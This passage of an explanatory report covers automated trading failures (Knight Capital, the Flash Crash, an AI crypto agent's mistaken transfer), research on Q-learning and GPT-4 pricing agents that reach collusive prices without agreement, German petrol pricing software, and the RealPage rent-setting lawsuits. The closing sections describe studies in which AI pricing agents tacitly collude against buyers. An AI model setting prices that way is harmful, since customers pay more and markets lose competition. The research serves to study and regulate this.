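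Staff then suspected the new code and made the problem worse by removing it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers began to run Power Peg too.

Knight also had a smaller loss to learn from. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to produce real price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. People with the power to make changes knew about the loss, but they fixed only that system and did not ask whether others could send mistaken orders. The firm was already familiar with loss limits, since one trading group had automatic shutdowns for some strategies.

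Knight's trading also affected other investors, giving some worse prices than they would otherwise have received and others better ones. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

The loss ended Knight's independence. On 1 July 2013 its parent company combined with the trading firm GETCO to form KCG Holdings. The removal of loss-making firms did act as a restraint here, but only eleven months after the trades. The threat of such a loss had also failed to make Knight double-check the installation, a simple step that the SEC concluded could have prevented the whole event.

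### Ignoring the price and learning too late

Waddell & Reed's program had access to a price that changed many times a second, but its rule did not use it. Faster or more accurate prices would have made no difference. The remedy was to include the price in the program's instructions or have someone outside the program stop the sale.

At Knight, people wanted to avoid losses and had the authority to stop the router, but they could not act fast enough. The damage from such a fault is roughly the loss per minute multiplied by the number of minutes until someone stops it. Knight's $460 million loss over 45 minutes averages about $10 million a minute, although the firm realised the loss on its accumulated positions and not trade by trade. At that rate, to limit the damage to the previous year's $7.5 million, staff would have had to notice the problem, decide that it was serious and disconnect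 the system within about 44 seconds.

Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed the $2 million limit in less than a second. If that limit had been connected to an automatic control, it would have stopped the router almost at once, without anyone needing to know what was wrong with it.

### Brakes outside the programs

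Regulators and exchanges responded to the Flash Crash by adding automatic trading pauses. The Dow had fallen 9.16%, which was not enough to trigger the existing market-wide halt. Two weeks after the crash, the chair of the SEC reported that the exchanges had proposed a new pause for individual stocks. According to Hedgeweek, trading in a stock would stop for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. Under this rule, trading in Accenture would have paused at around $36, before the price reached one cent.

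Price bands later replaced these pauses. They block trades more than a set percentage above or below a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. With a 5% band, a stock that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. The average moves with the market, so bands can slow a fall without preventing it. They also offer limited protection against a fault like Knight's, because a program can lose a lot of money over millions of trades without moving any one stock's price far.

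Pre-trade risk limits deal with that problem by checking orders before they reach the exchange. In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that appear to be mistakes. The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight's router failed, but it did not prevent the loss because Knight had not connected such a limit to the router. Knight's chief executive had signed the required annual certificate, but because of a drafting error it confirmed only that the firm had "processes" to comply. In its first case under the rule, the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, far less than the trading loss.

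### AI agents with real accounts

Both programs followed narrow, fixed rules. They could not read the news, assess whether a collapsing price mattered or change their plans. A language model agent with the same selling task might notice the collapse and stop, or ask its principal what to do. It might also keep selling, and no one could tell in advance which it would do just by reading its instructions. Anyone who read the 9% rule, however, could have seen that it ignored price.

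The evidence on speed also applies only partly to AI agents. Knight's router completed almost 1,500 trades a second, far more than a language model could consider one at a time. But an agent can start an ordinary trading program, and it can empty an account with one large transfer. The evidence on external limits applies better, because a price band or capital limit blocks an order regardless of what kind of software sent it. However, many payments and transfers have no such checks.

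A transfer of this kind caused one of the documented losses by an AI agent. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reports that Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built an agent called Lobstar Wilde, gave it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". On 22 February 2026, within three days of the agent's launch, a user on X asked it for a small amount of cryptocurrency, and it sent its entire holding of its own token.

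Accounts of the size and cause differ. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reported that the agent sent about 52.4 million tokens instead of 52,439, and valued them at roughly $250,000. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) put the value at $441,000. The recipient could reportedly sell only about $40,000 worth because there were so few buyers. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) instead attributed the transfer to a software crash that erased the agent's record of its balance, after which it mistook everything it held for a recent purchase. The source is weak, but if its explanation is right, the fault resembles Knight's, where the router also lacked a correct count of what it had already done.

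Market prices could not restrain Lobstar Wilde because it was giving tokens away, so its budget was the only limit. A cap on the size of each transfer would have stopped the mistake, much as a pre-trade limit would have stopped Knight's router.

Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reported that Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull introduced AI trading agents for ordinary customers in 2026, and that US lawmakers began asking the SEC whether such trading was safe. All five platforms leave the risk of bad investment decisions with the customer. The US fund that protects brokerage customers covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, but not trades that an agent should not have made.

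Robinhood gives each customer's agent a separate account, which the customer funds, and notifies the customer of every trade. The account limits how much money the agent can reach, even when the customer isn't watching. The notifications help only if the customer reads them in time, which Knight's staff failed to do with 97 e-mails.

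## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

The selling program of 2010 and Knight's router followed fixed rules, so their losses could not change what they did. In simulated markets, programs that adjust their prices after every round of sales often learn to charge more than the competitive price. Market discipline ought to work better on these programs than on fixed ones, because each round's profit or loss affects the prices they set next.

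### Learning from profit alone

Q-learning is a method of learning by trial and error that the computer scientist Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for each state, or situation it could be in, and a column for each action it could take. For a pricing program, the state can be the prices that it and its rival charged in the last round, and the action is its next price. Each entry estimates the total profit the program will earn if it charges that price now and chooses the best prices afterwards. Later profit counts for less, according to the discount factor δ.

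After each round the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the new state)

The learning rate α determines how far a single result moves the estimate. Suppose both sellers charged a high price last round, and one program's estimate for cutting its price is 6.00. It makes the cut, earns 0.37 and arrives in a state where its best estimate is 5.00. If α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, the new estimate is

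0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.37 + 0.95 × 5.00) = 5.87

The estimate for cutting the price has fallen, even if the cut earned more that round than a high price would have, because the cut led to a state in which estimated future profit is lower. A program whose only feedback is profit can therefore learn that undercutting does not pay, without any representation of a rival or a price war.

The program explores by sometimes picking a price at random, because it would learn little about the other prices if it always chose the one with the highest estimate. The chance of a random price usually starts at 100% and shrinks as e^(−βt), where t is the number of rounds played. When β is 0.000004, the chance is still 67% after 100,000 rounds but only 2% after a million.

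### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market. The two products differed slightly, so the cheaper seller did not win every customer. With prices in dollars, the share of potential customers who buy from seller 1 is

share = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (1 + e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the 1 represents people who buy nothing. Each unit costs $1. The competitive price is $1.47, at which each seller earns 22.3 cents per potential customer. The monopoly price is about $1.93, at which each earns 33.8 cents.

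The programs could choose among 15 prices from $1.43 to $1.97 and remembered only the last round. Each program's table therefore had 3,375 entries, one for each price in each of 225 possible states. The programs started with no knowledge of demand, could not communicate and had no instruction to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions at each combination of settings and ended a session once neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds. Sessions lasted from about 400,000 rounds to several million.

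The average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the learning and exploration settings. It was 0.85 in the version that the researchers studied most closely, so each seller earned about 32 cents, which is 44% more than it would have earned under competition. Changes to the market lowered the index but did not bring it near zero.

| Market | Average collusion index |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 0.85 |
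| One seller has half the other's unit cost | 0.76 |
| Demand varies at random (larger variation tested) | 0.70 |
| 100 possible prices | 0.70 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Another seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |

Klein, in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, found that Q-learning programs also reach collusive prices when they take turns setting prices, if they have few prices to choose from. With more prices, they tend to settle into price cycles that stay above the competitive level.

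Calvano and colleagues also tested conditions in which theory rules out collusion. When they lowered δ to 0.35, which gave profits in later rounds little weight, the index fell to 0.16. Rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price would alone produce an index of about 0.12. Programs with no memory, which cannot react to a price cut, also priced almost competitively.

### A forced price cut

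To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues let the programs settle, forced one to cut its price for one round, and then let it choose freely again. The table shows a typical case in which both sellers were charging $1.78 before the cut. The prices are averages from the experiment, and the profits, in cents per potential customer, are calculated from the demand formula.

| Round | Price of the seller that cuts | Rival's price | Profit of the seller that cuts | Rival's profit |
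|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | $1.78 | $1.78 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| Forced cut | $1.58 | $1.78 | 35.5 | 21.4 |
| Next round | $1.55 | $1.54 | 24.9 | 25.5 |

The seller earns an extra 3.2 cents from the price cut, but earns 7.4 cents less than usual in the next round. Prices climb back gradually, usually within five to seven rounds, and profits stay below normal until then. Over the whole period, the cut lowers the seller's discounted profit by 3–4%, and it is unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

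When the researchers forced one seller to make only a small cut, to $1.74, its rival dropped to about $1.54 and the seller itself dropped to about $1.55. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as punishment, whereas there would be no reason for prices to fall further first if the system were just drifting back to its usual prices.

### Punishment or failed learning

The strongest challenge to that reading is a replication. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same high prices and the same response to a forced price cut. They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival again cut its price, on average from $1.78 to about $1.51, and prices then recovered. A rule that deters undercutting would not need to cut the price when the other seller raises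 its own.

In 914 of the pairs, all 225 states eventually led back to the same prices, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar figure, 92% of sessions, as a sign that the programs reliably resumed cooperation.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best possible plan against each program's fixed strategy. One round of undercutting usually lost money, but the best longer plan raised discounted profit by an average of 17.5%. The original experiment found missed gains averaging only 0.2%, a difference they attribute to the earlier test considering fewer alternatives. The replication also used a somewhat different training procedure, but when they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the gain from the best plan was still 10.4%.

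Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, showed how the forced-cut test can mislead. They limited sellers to two prices, $1.47 and $1.93, so that they could examine every strategy. In one example, seller A undercuts for one round and earns 36.8 cents instead of 33.8. Both sellers charge the low price in the next round, which leaves A with 22.3 cents, and then both return to the high price. B seems to have punished A, but A's strategy contains no response when B undercuts, so B is missing the chance to earn 36.8 cents every round by always charging the low price.

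In their simulations of this two-price market, about 43% of sessions ended with both programs using strategies that reward high prices and punish cuts. But the programs both charged the high price about 75% of the time, which means that many of the high prices had another cause. The theory in *Learning to Charge More* (2025) is compatible with this result. It gives one set of conditions under which Q-learning sustains high prices with punishment and another under which it does so without punishment.

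Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, used programs that ignored future profit, so punishment could play no role. Two sellers offered the same product, which cost them $2 to supply, and buyers would pay up to $10. Programs that learned only from the price they had charged settled well above $2, while programs that also calculated what every other price would have earned quickly reached the competitive level.

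A program of the simpler kind can keep charging a high price even when a lower one would earn more. Suppose both sellers charge $7 and split the customers, so that each earns $2.50 per customer in the market. A price of $6.90 would win all the customers and earn $4.90. But if the program tried $6.90 earlier, when its rival charged less, it earned nothing and lowered its estimate of what that price earns. Unless it tries $6.90 again, it will not learn that the price would now earn more than $7.

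In reply, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, traced this failure to the way the programs explored. Asker and colleagues had set all the starting estimates too high, which makes a program try each price until poor results lower its estimate. With neutral starting estimates and random exploration, programs without memory charged about $1.07, the lowest profitable price available to them, for a product that cost $1. Asker and colleagues had less success when they added random exploration to their own programs. It helped more to build in the fact that raising a price does not increase sales.

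*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) also found that more thorough exploration made Q-learning programs more competitive, and that certain more sophisticated programs could exploit the ones that seemed to collude. But when Asker and colleagues made their better-informed programs value future profit, prices rose above the competitive level again, though not as high as with the simpler programs. Part of that increase came from the threat that a price cut would lead to lower profits later.

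It is well established that prices end up high in this simulated market, but much less certain that punishment keeps them there. Punishment is probably part of the reason, and how large a part depends on how the programs learn.

### Slow learning and familiar rivals

The programs learn so slowly that real firms may never see these results. With mid-range settings, learning took an average of 850,000 rounds. A seller that changes its price once a day would need more than 2,300 years, and one that changes it every minute would need about 19 months.

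Den Boer and colleagues point out that this defeats the programs' objective. With δ at 0.95, the first 165 rounds account for more than 99.9% of the profit total that each program is supposed to maximise, and it chooses almost every price in those rounds at random. Random pricing earned 28.0 cents a round, against 22.3 for competitive pricing, but only because most of the 15 prices on the researchers' list were above the competitive price. With a list centred on the competitive price, it would have earned 17.2 cents.

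In the two-price simulations, collusive strategies disappeared as δ approached one, even though a higher δ gives distant profit more weight and so makes collusion easier to sustain in theory. Collusion may have been harder to learn because the correct estimates become very large, and the programs stop exploring before their tables reach those values.

Calvano and colleagues reply that their programs began to earn extra profit long before they finished learning, that firms could train programs in simulation before using them, and that newer learning methods are faster. But a program trained in simulation will meet unfamiliar rivals. When the researchers paired programs from different sessions, the collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso turned learning off and found no such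 recovery. Average prices in their test fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

This dependence on a familiar partner leaves some room for competition, since a new entrant or a rival's software update can break the pattern, at least for a while. It also makes accidental collusion less likely. In the published version of *Artificial Collusion* (online June 2026), den Boer and colleagues note that to collude, the sellers must use the same program with the same settings and price list, and start at the same moment. They argue that this much coordination suggests the sellers would need an explicit cartel agreement. A firm would also have a reason to abandon Q-learning, because the first alternative pricing rule they tried outperformed it. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that there is no evidence that Q-learning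 is widely used in pricing.

### The loss that the programs never received

These objections weaken the case that Q-learning threatens real shoppers today, but they do not show that profit feedback is enough to restrain a seller. The programs had no hidden goal and did not ignore losses. They learned to charge high prices by responding to profit feedback alone.

If both sellers charge $1.78 instead of the competitive $1.47, together they gain about 20 cents per potential customer, while buyers lose about 27 cents by economists' standard measure for this demand formula. The share of people who buy anything falls from 94% to 83%. The programs' update formula reflects this lower sales volume, but the higher margin more than makes up for it. The formula does not include the buyers' own loss.

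The remedy for high prices depends on their cause. If a program has not found a profitable price cut, a better learning algorithm may find it and bring prices down. A better algorithm will not help if the program has correctly learned that price cuts lead to lower profits later.

### Learning programs that trade securities

The same two explanations appear in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), a study of simulated financial markets. The traders were programs that had private information about an asset's value and used reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. A market maker set the price. The programs earned profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication.

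A simplified example shows what they could gain. Two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112. Each share either of them buys raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price. The table shows one trader's profit.

| | The other trader buys 3 | The other trader buys 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 3 | $18 | $15 |
| Buys 4 | $20 | $16 |

Each trader earns more by buying four shares, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both stop at three than if they both buy four. Stopping at three also makes the price less informative, because it ends at $106 instead of $108, further from the share's true value of $112.

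Dou and colleagues identify two ways programs can sustain such restraint. One is a price-trigger strategy. The traders cannot see each other's orders, but a price of $107 suggests that somebody bought too much, and each can respond by trading more aggressively for a time. Random orders from other investors could also move the price to $107, so the signal is useful only when such orders are few. Dou and colleagues found this mechanism where random trading was low and many investors did not respond to information.

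Under other conditions, the cause was over-pruning bias, in which programs discard good strategies too readily. Suppose a program buys four shares while its rival buys three, and random orders push the price up by another $5, to $112. The program earns nothing, lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders, and returns to small ones. A lucky result would raise the estimate, but the program would then keep placing large orders, and later results would correct it. Errors that favour caution therefore last longer. If all the programs share this bias, they all keep their orders small and profit as a result.

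The columnist Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the researchers' use of the word "collusion", asking how there can be collusion without agreement or intent. That is a reasonable objection to any accusation of wrongdoing, but prices are still less informative, whatever economists call the behaviour.

No one has shown that real trading programs have learned either pattern. But slow learning would be less of an obstacle in financial markets than in shops. Calvano and colleagues noted that trading programs could complete millions of rounds in days or even hours.

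## Pricing software at German petrol stations and in American rental housing

Simulated pricing programs raised prices only after hundreds of thousands of rounds, in markets that economists had designed. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), the first study of widespread pricing software in a real market, found that German petrol stations using such software earned higher margins, but only if they had local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them adopted it.

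Pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017. Suppliers say their programs train on past prices, sales and costs, then keep adjusting prices to earn more, usually without human involvement. Since 2013, German law has required stations to report every price change to a government unit, which passes the data on to apps and websites. The government wanted to help drivers find cheap petrol, but the data also lets each station's software track rivals' prices minute by minute.

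### Finding the software in the prices

No public record lists the stations that bought pricing software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), list four markers of such changes in a summary that shares the study's title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The markers are the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to rivals, and the responses to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each marker, the researchers used a statistical test to find the week in which the station's behaviour changed most. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two markers changed within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

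An earlier draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), gives more detail but used only three markers. It covers 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018. Stations where the number of daily price changes shifted suddenly went from about six a day to nine. Those where the response time shifted went from reacting to a rival in 64 minutes to 54.

Stations choose whether to adopt the software, so simply comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading. Adopters were already in denser areas with more competition, and they may also have had better managers. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that makes adoption more likely but has no other effect on a station's margin. Theirs was the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may pay for training or equipment across the country, and one town's petrol market is unlikely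 to influence that decision.

Suppose 40% of brand A's other stations and 5% of brand B's have adopted the software. In the draft, each percentage point of difference raises a station's own chance of adopting by about 0.65 points, so a brand A station is about 23 points more likely to adopt than a similar brand B station. If margins rise by 0.18 cents a litre more at brand A's stations than at brand B's, this implies that the software raises margins by 0.18/0.23, or about 0.8 cents a litre, at each station that adopts it.

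The result depends heavily on this method, because the draft's simple comparison showed almost no effect on margins. The method would fail if brands that promoted the software also changed their pricing in some other way at the same time. Two checks offer some reassurance. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave each station the adoption rate of a random brand, and it remained when they replaced the brand's adoption rate with local broadband quality.

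### Margins with and without a rival

The draft reports these changes in margin, in euro cents per litre. The average margin was 8.3 cents, on a pump price of about €1.36.

| Stations | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| Adopter with no competitor in its postcode | +0.3 cents (not statistically significant) |
| Adopter with competitors in its postcode | +0.9 cents (11%) |
| Two stations in the postcode, one adopts | No change |
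| Two stations in the postcode, both adopt | +3.2 cents (38%) |

The published study reports the same pattern and extends the last two results to areas with three stations. Clark and Ershov, who summarise the accepted version, give an increase of almost 40% where every station adopted. The average increase across all adopters changed more between versions, from 9% in the draft to about 15% in the later one. According to the draft, pump prices rose by 4 cents a litre where both stations in a two-station area adopted, adding €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

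Stations without competitors are a useful comparison because software can raise margins in harmless ways, such as by predicting demand or tracking wholesale costs more closely, and these should help stations without competitors too. But the draft's estimate for those stations has a standard error of 0.5 cents, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to +1.3 cents. That range includes the 0.9 cents found for stations with competitors.

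The comparison between two-station areas is more convincing, since one station's software made no difference until its rival had software too. But it rests on only about 100 postcodes where both stations adopted the software, out of nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes in the draft.

In those areas, stations also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, which would discourage undercutting, but no more likely to respond to a price increase. Ordinary competitors also match price cuts. Matching leads to high prices only if it happens so quickly that the first station gains almost nothing by cutting. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, and Assad and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the programs were learning.

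### What the price data cannot show

The researchers never saw the software and do not know which program any station used, what goal its owner had set or whether two neighbouring stations had the same supplier. Sources also disagree about whether the Danish company a2i Systems operated in Germany. Harrington (2024) wrote that stations there had widely adopted its software, and a German trade magazine reported in December 2017 that the software had been available since the summer. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in the German market.

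Margins might have risen because two separate programs learned to avoid price cuts, as in the simulations, or because two stations bought the same program, which used one pricing rule for both. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of suppliers to find out which is more common.

The speed of the change is another reason to doubt that these programs learned the same way as the simulated ones. At nine price changes a day, Calvano and colleagues' programs would typically have taken about 259 years to learn, but German margins began to rise after about one year, or some 3,300 price changes. If the stations' programs did learn to keep prices high, they used a faster method or started with a lot of knowledge.

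The study is fairly good evidence that pricing software weakened competition between neighbouring stations, but much weaker evidence that the programs learned to do this on their own.

### How RealPage recommended rents

Much more is known about RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to American landlords, because the US government and renters sued it. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) calls it the country's largest supplier of such software for ordinary apartment buildings.

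Two of RealPage's products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, drew on private data from competing landlords. They collected rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from landlords' property management systems. In AI Revenue Management, one model estimated how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment, and two others estimated how likely current tenants were to renew. The software used these estimates to calculate supply and demand at the building and recommend a rent for each type of apartment. Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, reviewed the recommendations daily, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on its settlement with the company.

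Private data is valuable to a landlord because advertised rents can hide discounts, such as a free month that a rival quietly offers to fill its building. Suppose two landlords each own 100 apartments and choose between a monthly rent of $2,000 and one of $1,900. The table shows how many apartments the first landlord rents out and its monthly income.

| | Rival still charges $2,000 | Rival has quietly cut to $1,900 |
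|---|---|---|
| Charge $2,000 | 95 let, $190,000 | 75 let, $150,000 |
| Charge $1,900 | 98 let, $186,200 | 95 let, $180,500 |

Undercutting gains little here, because the building is already nearly full. But keeping the rent at $2,000 is risky if the rival may have cut. The landlord earns more on average at $2,000 only if it is at least 89% sure that the rival has not cut. Without the rival's data, it may well cut its rent to be safe. With the data, it can see that the rival is still charging $2,000 and do the same. The landlords don't have to speak to each other, and renters in both buildings pay an extra $100 a month.

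The same data could also lower rents, since a landlord who learns that a rival has cut its rents does better to lower its own. The effect therefore depends partly on the software's other rules. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage's "guardrails" overrode the normal calculation in ways that tended to push rents up, and that some features limited price decreases.

### The lawsuit and its settlement

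The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. They alleged mainly that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information through RealPage, that landlords had also agreed to use software they knew would align their prices, and that RealPage had used its store of data to monopolise the market for rent-setting software. The complaint quotes RealPage and landlords explaining the alignment of prices with the saying that a rising tide raises "all ships". It also alleges that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's meetings.

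RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. The main terms restrict both its data and its software's features:

- The software cannot use competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent, apart from narrow exceptions.
- RealPage can train its models on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases.
- Existing models cannot distinguish between areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on private data cannot distinguish between areas smaller than the whole country.
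- Limits on rent increases and decreases must be symmetrical, and each landlord must choose its own.
- RealPage cannot make it harder for landlords to reject a recommendation.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

RealPage pays no damages under this settlement and admits no wrongdoing, Newsday reported. By July 2026, a Justice Department (2026) filing in the case referred to the judgment as entered. During the public consultation, David Fisher of the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, had questioned whether the terms would end data sharing and price alignment. In *Closing Costs* (2026), he supported both goals but urged the department to answer such questions.

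Several landlords have settled too. In March 2026, a judge approved the government's settlement with Greystar, Fowler (2026) reported in *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*. Willow Bridge agreed in July not to use any product that sets rents with other landlords' private data. LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

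Renters had brought their own lawsuits from late 2022 against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements in October 2026, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The fund is $359,925,000, according to the Angeion Group's official settlement website, and is for people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

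### Rents and the case for the software

The settlements do not establish how much the software raised rents. According to ProPublica, prosecutors cited a landlord who told RealPage that it began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. The example includes no comparison with similar buildings that did not use the software. A 2024 study of apartment rentals by Calder-Wang and Kim found evidence of both harm and benefit to competition.

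RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said that the company believed its use of data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies". Software that tracks supply and demand closely could have that effect in a weak market, where a landlord might otherwise leave apartments empty for weeks before accepting that the rent is too high. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that favours free markets, defends pricing software more broadly. Firms must watch their competitors to compete on price, and Cato argues that algorithms mostly make this old practice cheaper.

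But following supply and demand does not make a price competitive. A monopolist also charges less when demand is weak. In the example of the two landlords, $2,000 and $1,900 are both sensible responses to demand, but it matters to renters which one the landlords settle on.

Defenders also point out that landlords can reject the software's advice. This differs from a cartel that punishes members who disobey, but how much it matters depends on how often landlords have a reason to refuse. A landlord who sees that its rival is still charging $2,000 has no reason to override a recommendation to do the same. People may also leave such software alone for convenience. One supplier of petrol pricing software, cited in Assad and colleagues' draft, reported that about 80–90% of station owners do not customise or interfere with its default operation.

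### Laws that require an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price fixing, prohibits separate parties from making agreements that restrain trade. If two station owners each watch the other's prices and decide not to cut their own, they have not made an agreement, even if drivers pay as much as they would under a cartel. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that independently adopts pricing software would not break the competition laws of most countries.

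This rule exists for practical reasons. High prices can also come from high costs or strong demand, and a court cannot inspect the pricing rules that human sellers keep in their heads. A court would also find it difficult to order a remedy, because no firm can set a sensible price while ignoring its rivals.

Software removes one of these obstacles, since its rules are in code. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could prohibit particular rules, or could test programs in simulated markets and flag any that respond to price cuts in ways that keep prices high. Such a test would have to try much more than a single price cut, because a response that looks like punishment can have another cause, as the Q-learning experiments showed. The test could also flag a program that only matches lower prices quickly.

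Existing law applied more easily to RealPage because every landlord had signed a contract with the same company. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the software supplier is the hub and the competing firms are the spokes. Fisher (2025) explains that sharing prices through a common intermediary can be illegal, particularly if the information is detailed, private or about future plans. He lists similar cases involving housing, hotels and health insurance payments.

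However, restrictions on private data would have little effect on pricing at the German petrol stations, because their software could get rivals' prices from a public system that the government created.

### New rules in California and New York

California's AB 325 amended the state's antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, from 1 January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", which Lathrop GPM's *California Amends Cartwright Act to Prohibit Common Pricing Algorithms* describes as a method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitor data to influence a price. The definition includes public as well as private data, so it is broader in that respect than the RealPage settlement.

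The law bans using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that using an algorithm in such an agreement was probably illegal already, so the law may not prohibit much that is new. It would not apply to two petrol stations that each ran their own pricing program, however high their prices rose.

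AB 325 may have more effect on which lawsuits survive their early stages. Plaintiffs must still describe a plausible conspiracy, but according to the California Legislature's analysis, they no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. That helps renters or shoppers who can see prices moving together but cannot yet see the software. Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) says it is unclear whether federal courts will apply the easier standard.

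New York's law, A1417B, focuses on recommended rents for housing, while California's rules cover all markets, according to Adams James, Ohana and Smith in *AB 325 and SB 763*.

### Earlier proposals in Germany and Britain

European authorities already treat an explicit agreement to fix prices through software like any other cartel. Their debate has been about programs that coordinate without such an agreement. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, concluded in 2018 that it needed more evidence before recommending changes. It suggested that if that evidence emerged, firms accused of an infringement might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it, and liability might extend to the outside experts who supplied the software.

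Similarly, the British government's Digital Competition Expert Panel thought in 2019 that a new legal approach might become necessary if there were more evidence of algorithms "tacitly co-ordinating of their own accord". The German petrol study has since provided some of that evidence, but it does not prove that the programs coordinated by themselves.

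## Language models that set prices against each other

Q-learning programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach high prices, which is the best reason to doubt that they threaten shoppers, but a language model can start setting prices without any training on the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) showed in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that pairs of GPT-4 agents charged prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds, although their instructions did not mention cooperation. German petrol stations with pricing software change their prices nine times a day, and at that rate 300 rounds take about a month.

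### How wording changed GPT-4's prices

Fish and colleagues used the same two-seller market as Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.92. In every round, each agent received its unit cost, a limit on what customers would pay, and up to 100 rounds of past prices with its own sales and profits. It also received its notes from the previous round, because the model keeps no memory between calls. It then wrote out its reasoning, updated its notes and set a price. The instructions did not include the demand formula or identify the competitor as a computer. The agents could affect each other only through their prices.

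The researchers compared two prompts, both of which made the user's long-run profit the top priority. One added a warning against actions that "undermine profitability". The other added a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". In 21 runs with the reminder, the average price was $1.69 and the collusion index was about 0.55. The prompt with the warning led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits close to the monopoly level. The reminder contained no new information, since agents given the warning prompt answered yes all 20 times when the researchers asked whether a lower price usually sells more.

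The agents' notes partly explain this, because agents without the reminder wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and asked the agent for a price again. The price rose by about 4 cents on average, whereas sentences about undercutting lowered it by about 4 cents. Each replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

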